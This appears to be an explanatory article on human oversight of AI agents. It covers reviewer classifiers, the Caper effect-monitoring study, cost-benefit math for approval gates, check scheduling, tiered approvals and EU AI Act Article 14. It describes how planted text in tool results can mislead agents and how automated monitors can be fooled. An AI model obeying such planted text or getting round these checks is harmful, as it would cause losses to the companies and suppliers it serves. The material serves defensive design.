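Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations or tool results. Anthropic removed the explanations so that Claude couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and the tool results because attackers can plant text in them. A similar classifier at the invoice company would never receive the thief's remark about a merger, so the remark couldn't directly influence its decision.

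The same design prevents the reviewer from checking where a value came from. In Anthropic's example, Claude uses a job number that the user never mentioned, and the classifier can't tell whether Claude found it in a search result or made it up. In the invoice example, the reviewer would see an instruction to process supplier updates and a matching request to replace one account number with another. Giving the reviewer the portal's message would show where the number came from, but the reviewer would then see the same false evidence as the agent.

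Wu and colleagues propose judging an action by its observed effects instead. Their system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and records which files it changes and which connections it attempts. A language model compares this record with the user's task. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result; otherwise, it restores the earlier state. This approach suits cases where the danger is hidden in a program that the command starts. In one test, a user asked for a database update, but the program also dropped three tables, and the record showed that the database had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB as a result.

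To test whether this evidence helps, Wu and colleagues paired each of the 102 dangerous tasks with a harmless twin. The twins had the same request, files and command, and differed only in what the program did when it ran. The table compares Caper with auto mode. The researchers used an OpenAI model as auto mode's classifier, so they didn't test the product exactly as Anthropic ships it.

| Reviewer | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
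|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | Does not apply |
| Auto mode with a substitute classifier | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's reviewer without the record of effects | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Caper | 7.8% | 1.0% |

With the record, Caper's reviewer could usually tell the twins apart, whereas without it the reviewer could avoid harm only by treating nearly everything as suspicious. The researchers designed these tasks around harm that isn't visible in the command text, which favours their system. But Caper also had the lowest rate of harm on SABER, at 6.7% compared with 14.8% for auto mode. Neither set of tasks included an attacker who knew about Caper and tried to deceive it.

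Caper can observe only what happens inside the isolated copy. Wu and colleagues switch off the copy's network access because restoring it can't undo a message that has reached another company. Restoring the copy can't undo a payment either, so the invoice company could test the change to the supplier's record in the copy, but not the transfer.

The rehearsal wouldn't expose the thief either. An honest change of account and a fraudulent one also look alike, but the difference between them lies outside the company's systems. In both cases, the record shows one account number replacing another, as the task requires. An automated reviewer could tell them apart only with outside evidence, such as the receiving bank's answer about whose account it is.

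## Which actions should wait for a person?

A clerk can get outside evidence that an automated reviewer lacks, for example by phoning the supplier. But her time costs money, honest suppliers have to wait for her decision, and she may approve the false account anyway. The company can't ask her about everything its agent does, so it has to choose which actions need her approval.

### When does an approval gate pay?

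The company can compare what a gate saves on an average action with what it costs. The gate pays when

p × d × H > c + (1 − p) × f × B

The left side is the expected benefit, where p is the chance that the action is harmful, d is the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful action, and H is the loss the company avoids when she catches one. The right side is the expected cost. Each review costs c, including the delay. The reviewer also refuses a share f of harmless actions, and each wrong refusal costs B.

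Suppose one change of bank account in 500 is false, so p is 0.002. Catching it saves $30,000, which is three days of payments to one supplier. A review costs $5, and refusing an honest supplier costs $50 in extra work and late payment. These figures are invented, but d and f can come from an experiment. With the conventional prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested, volunteers refused 45% of harmful proposals and 8.3% of harmless ones. For each change of account, this gives

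benefit = 0.002 × 0.45 × $30,000 = $27

cost = $5 + 0.998 × 0.083 × $50 = $9.14

The gate therefore leaves the company about $18 better off per change. The table uses the same costs and refusal rates for other cases, except that in the second row the reviewer catches only 10% of false changes.

| Action | Chance it is harmful | Loss avoided | Benefit of the gate | Cost of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
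| Change of bank account | 0.2% | $30,000 | $27.00 | $9.14 |
| The same change, with a weaker reviewer | 0.2% | $30,000 | $6.00 | $9.14 |
| $5,000 payment to an unchanged account | 0.01% | $5,000 | $0.23 | $9.15 |
| $250,000 payment to an unchanged account | 0.01% | $250,000 | $11.25 | $9.15 |

Requiring a person to approve ordinary payments would waste money. At this level of risk, reviewing a payment to an unchanged account would be worth the cost only if the payment exceeded about $203,000.

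The gate on account changes costs more than it saves if d falls below about 15%, which could easily happen. If the clerk checks the new number only in the supplier portal, her d for this fraud may be close to zero. The 45% is probably too high anyway for a queue in which fraud is rare. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, people rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate the benefit is about $8, slightly less than the cost. Reviewers who accept nearly everything also refuse fewer honest suppliers, which lowers the cost toward $5, but the company then gets very little protection for its money.

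Spending more on each review may be better. Suppose the clerk calls every supplier on the number already on file, which raises the cost of a review to $20 and her chance of catching a false change to 90%. The benefit rises to $54 and the total cost to about $24, so the company gains $30 per change instead of $18.

The value of H depends on the company's other limits, because a gate's benefit should include only losses that nothing else would prevent. If a three-day hold on payments to new accounts already stops half of the frauds, the average loss left for the gate to prevent is $15,000 and its benefit is $13.50, which still exceeds its cost, but by much less than without the hold.

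### What does an average risk hide?

The value of p in this calculation is an average over many changes, and very different patterns of fraud can produce the same average.

Suppose two companies each process 1,000 account changes a year, with p at 0.002. At the first, thieves steal two suppliers' passwords each year, in different months, and each theft leads to one false change. At the second, nothing happens for almost five years, and then someone steals the portal's signing key and sends ten false changes in a morning. Without a gate, both lose an average of $60,000 a year, but the second loses $300,000 at once. The second company's true p is close to zero for most of those five years and close to one on the morning of the attack, so 0.002 is only its average over the whole period.

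A gate can be more useful when false changes come in a cluster. If the clerk has an independent 45% chance of catching each of the ten, the chance that she misses all of them is 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.25%. If the company stops accepting changes from the portal as soon as she catches one, she will have approved only about 1.2 false changes on average, a loss of roughly $37,000. If she just refuses the ones she notices and continues, she approves 5.5 on average and the company loses $165,000. The company should therefore treat one confirmed fraud as evidence about the source, suspend the source and recheck the changes it recently accepted from there.

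But her ten decisions may not be independent. If she confirms each change through the portal, she makes the same mistake ten times and the thief gets the full $300,000. In that case, the 45% would be a poor predictor of how she performs on the morning of the theft.

The company can update p as it learns more. With the costs above, requiring approval for a $5,000 payment is worthwhile once more than about one payment in 250 is harmful. The rate for ordinary payments is far below that. After a confirmed fraud, the rate for payments to accounts that the portal has recently changed is probably far above it, so these payments should wait for approval until someone has checked the accounts, even though they needed no approval the day before.

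The rule also treats a loss of $3 million as 100 times as bad as a loss of $30,000. A company that would go bankrupt after losing $3 million should pay more to avoid that loss than the rule suggests.

### Where should checks go in a long task?

An agent often takes dozens of steps to finish a task, and checking every one can take longer than doing the task by hand. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculate where to place checks so that a person spends as little time as possible.

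The researchers first watched eight people use commercial agents. Seven disliked having to wait until the end to check the result. When the result looked wrong, people usually went through the agent's steps from the beginning to find the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited for it to redo the rest.

Their model turns this routine into an expected time. For each possible position of the next check, it adds up

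- the time to confirm the latest result;
- the chance that every step since the last check was correct, multiplied by the time needed to finish from there;
- for each step that might contain the first mistake, the chance of a mistake there, multiplied by the time to find it, correct it, redo the work and finish.

The program works backwards from the end of the task, choosing the check position with the lowest expected time at each point. In a five-step example where each step has a 70% to 90% chance of success, it places checks after steps two, three and five, but not after step four.

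Checks matter in long tasks because the chance of a mistake grows with each step. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes ten steps without a mistake only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Zhou and colleagues chose success rates of 87.5% to 93% per step to match agents of their time, and a more reliable agent would need fewer checks.

They tested the schedule with 48 people from a university, using a simulated agent whose speed and mistakes they controlled. Participants supervised it while it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game, once with the model's checks and once with a single check at the end. The model's checks reduced the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. The checks reduced the time by about 29% when the agent made its mistake early, but added 4.5% when it made the mistake late.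 Six of each participant's seven trials contained a mistake, so the time saved would probably be smaller with an agent that usually got everything right.

This model and the rule for approval gates both weigh the burden of checking against the expected loss from a mistake. But Zhou and colleagues count only time, and they assume that the agent can redo a wrong step. Redoing a payment takes seconds, but it doesn't bring back money sent to a thief. Their checks also come after the steps they cover, so in a payment workflow the money could leave before anyone checked. They also assume that a person who checks a wrong result will recognise it, which sets d to 100%, but participants failed to identify an existing error in five of the 40 trials with commercial agents.

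Another difficulty arises when a company learns p from experience. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with an estimate of the agent's accuracy and raising it after every success. Suppose the invoice company does this for the portal, starting from one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. After n honest changes in a row, its estimate of the chance that the next one is false is

1 / (n + 2)

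Requiring human approval for account changes is no longer worthwhile once p falls below about one in 1,476. A company following the formula would therefore drop the requirement after roughly 1,475 honest changes, even though those changes don't make the portal's signing key any more secure. The formula works for an agent that makes random mistakes, but not for a thief, who can wait until the checks stop before submitting a fraudulent change.

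Zhou and colleagues' proposals for future versions of their model could address this problem. They suggest counting money and risk as well as time, and considering mandatory checks for high-stakes actions regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy. The invoice company could use the present model for work it can easily repeat, such as matching invoices to purchase orders, and always require a person's approval before the agent changes an account.

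Chen (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, also concludes that effective oversight has to draw people's attention to the decisive moments early enough for them to intervene, and that involving people as much as possible isn't enough.

### Approval for every consequential action

The most cautious policy is to require approval for every action with serious consequences. OpenAI comes close to this. It advises companies to treat production changes, movements of sensitive data, and material external or financial actions as "consequential boundaries", each with an enforced limit, a required approval and a way to recover.

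The best argument for this policy is that a company rarely knows p and may learn that its estimate was wrong only after an irreversible loss. A rule that covers every transfer of money is also easy to understand and audit. It exempts no class of transfers that a thief could use to avoid review, and it makes someone answerable for each transfer.

At the invoice company, however, requiring approval for all 200 daily payments would cost about $1,830 a day and save an average of $45. Repeated approvals may also make the clerk less attentive to the few that matter. Designers often leave out approval steps. Fewer than 3% of the public n8n workflows placed a person between a model's output and an outside action.

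OpenAI doesn't say that a person must approve every payment. Its checklist calls only for an independent check, and elsewhere it allows a policy decision instead of an approval and recommends thresholds that let routine work continue. For example, a payment system could refuse anything above a fixed amount.

Approval also has to come early enough. OpenAI describes an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies. Even if a person must approve each reply, the agent has already read the sensitive records by then and might disclose them through another route. A company that counts only sending as consequential would miss that risk.

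OpenAI has an interest in this advice because it sells agents, and its guide states that whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for the outcome. An approval gate leaves much of the work of preventing harm to the customer's employees. Salesforce does the same when it points to human approval after researchers find a way to steal data through its product. The advice can still be right, but a customer should also ask what the vendor will fix in its own software.

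### Tiers by impact

Another policy reserves people for the riskiest decisions. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends this for changes to an agent itself, such as giving it a new tool. It doesn't apply these tiers to the individual actions an agent takes. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* sets out three tiers:

| Risk | Examples of changes | What AWS requires |
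|---|---|---|
| Low | Minor wording changes in a prompt, logging settings | Automated tests |
| Medium | A new tool connection, a restructured prompt | Automated tests and review by a colleague |
| High | More autonomy, a new model, changed safeguards | Automated tests and approval by several people, including a technical lead and a business owner |

AWS argues that requiring a signature for every change creates bottlenecks and gives people a reason to bypass the process. Automated tests run before human review, so nobody spends time on a change that fails them. AWS also warns that approvers without clear criteria make inconsistent decisions. For the invoice clerk, a clear criterion might be confirmation through a second channel.

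The invoice company can apply the same idea to actions. Its agent could answer questions about payment dates without approval, make ordinary payments within fixed limits, and wait for the clerk before changing an account. This agrees with the calculation above, where the account change justified a review but the $5,000 payment didn't.

Tiers create a new risk, because attackers can aim for the lower ones. If only payments above $203,000 need approval, a dishonest supplier can send several invoices for $200,000. The company can make splitting less useful by counting the total paid to each supplier over a week, but a patient thief may still find an amount that nobody reviews.

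Rating actions one at a time can also miss failures that result from a combination of actions, such as the raw invoice rows sent to the auditor. OpenAI calls these combinations "excessive agency" and lists them among the failures to test for. OWASP, which publishes lists of software security risks, uses the same term as a heading in its list for language models.

Updates are also hard to assign to a tier. OpenAI advises companies to block newly exposed actions until the tool's owner has reviewed them, for instance when a read-only connector gains the ability to write. This policy wouldn't necessarily have caught the harmful postmark-mcp update, which didn't need to expose any new actions.

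When an approver doesn't respond in time, AWS suggests automatic approval for low-risk changes and a backup approver for riskier ones. Automatic approval is reasonable for a logging setting, but a change of bank account shouldn't go through just because nobody responded.

AWS sells services for running agents, recommends automated tests that include its own product, and benefits when approval doesn't slow customers down. Still, its argument about people bypassing a slow approval process applies to any company where they can do so.

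### Review after the action

Some companies prefer to let the agent act first and check the results themselves afterward. AWS makes automatic rollback the default when a change that passed its tests later causes an agent's quality to fall below a set level. It recommends testing the rollback every three months, because otherwise a company may not find out until an emergency that the rollback doesn't work.

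Reviewing actions after the agent takes them avoids delay and lets the reviewer see what happened instead of what the agent said it would do. This suits actions that are easy to reverse. Companies that sell agents have a commercial incentive to favour later review, because an agent that rarely stops for approval looks more useful. Users have their own reasons to favour it, and some experienced Claude Code users switch to automatic approval.

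The value of later review depends on how much of the loss the company can still prevent. If the clerk reviews account changes at the end of each day, the thief has already received that day's two payments, so the clerk can save only $20,000 of the $30,000. With d and the costs unchanged, the expected benefit per change falls from $27 to $18, and the company's net gain falls from about $18 to $9. If the software also holds payments to new accounts for three days, the clerk can still save the full $30,000, provided that someone reviews the change before the hold ends.

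Later review also makes sampling possible. Suppose the clerk investigates five of the day's 200 payments, chosen at random, and still has a 45% chance of recognising a bad one. If a thief has redirected all 200, the chance that she finds at least one is

1 − 0.55⁵ ≈ 95%

She would do this with five reviews instead of 200. If the thief has redirected only the 20 payments that go to ten suppliers each day, the chance falls to about 21% a day. If he has redirected just one payment, it is about 1%. Random sampling can therefore detect a large compromise with few reviews, but it is unlikely to catch a single theft. The company could improve the odds by sampling mainly payments to recently changed accounts. These figures assume that the clerk uses evidence from outside the portal.

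### Immediate action when delay costs more

Sometimes waiting causes more damage than a mistake would. If an intruder is copying files from a server, he can keep copying while a request to disconnect it waits for approval. The Drift thefts lasted ten days, and a customer that wrongly disconnected Drift could have reconnected it later. AWS also observes that people bypass heavy approval procedures in emergencies.

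Suppose a monitoring system reports an intrusion, and a real intruder would do $1,000 of damage a minute. A person needs 15 minutes to respond, so waiting costs $15,000 if the alarm is real. The agent could disconnect one server, which costs $2,000 if the alarm is false, or shut down the whole payment system, which costs $100,000 if it is false. The chance of a false alarm is p, and d is still 45%. The table compares the benefit of a gate with the cost of the delay alone.

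| Action | 20% of alarms are false | 90% of alarms are false |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect one server | Benefit $180, delay $12,000 | Benefit $810, delay $1,500 |
| Shut down all payments | Benefit $9,000, delay $12,000 | Benefit $40,500, delay $1,500 |

If most alarms are genuine, the company should act at once in both cases. If an attacker is sending false alarms to disrupt the business, the company should still disconnect the server at once but wait for a person to approve the shutdown. The company may not know which situation it is in, because a compromised monitoring system looks the same as a working one. Disconnecting the one server immediately is right either way, at least with these numbers. This supports OpenAI's advice to automate only pre-approved, well-bounded containment and leave material or ambiguous incidents to human responders.

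The agent also has to take the right immediate action. OpenAI points out that stopping a task may leave a valid access token in another service, while revoking a credential doesn't stop work already in progress. A company needs to be able to do both to contain an intruder or a misled agent, and OpenAI recommends practising both before giving agents broad autonomy.

OpenAI, which sells agents, describes them as well equipped to help with incident response. Independent researchers Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) are more cautious. In *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, they reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers and concluded that the field has built agents that can act, but not yet agents with bounded authority or auditable behaviour. They also stress that an agent that changes access rules carries a different risk from one that summarises alerts. Their conclusion is about research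 systems, so a commercial product may have better controls, but a buyer should ask to see those controls before letting the product act without approval.

### What does EU law require?

The EU's AI Act contains a rule on human oversight, Article 14, which applies only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a page with the current legal text, the people who oversee such a system must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

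- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it safely.

Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use, much like the policy of tiers. It doesn't generally require someone to approve each action beforehand. A system that lets people watch, reverse and stop its work could meet these requirements without an approval gate. The article mentions automation bias but sets no limit on the share of harmful actions that reviewers may accept.

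It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising people's faces at a distance. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. The uses fall into eight areas in the Act's Annex III, which the data law site datenrecht.ch lists from the Commission's draft guidelines: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The system must also serve one of the purposes specified for its area, according to *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.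 Annex I covers products such as toys and medical devices, if EU law requires an outside body to assess them.

These categories probably cover an agent that ranks job applicants and might cover one that repairs a power company's computer systems, but they probably don't cover one that only pays suppliers. The same model could run all three, so a company has to consider what each agent does.

These requirements do not apply yet because an amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex and in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028, as the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms.

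Systems in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change. A private company that starts using a hiring agent in 2026 and never significantly changes its design could therefore keep using it after December 2027 without meeting Article 14.
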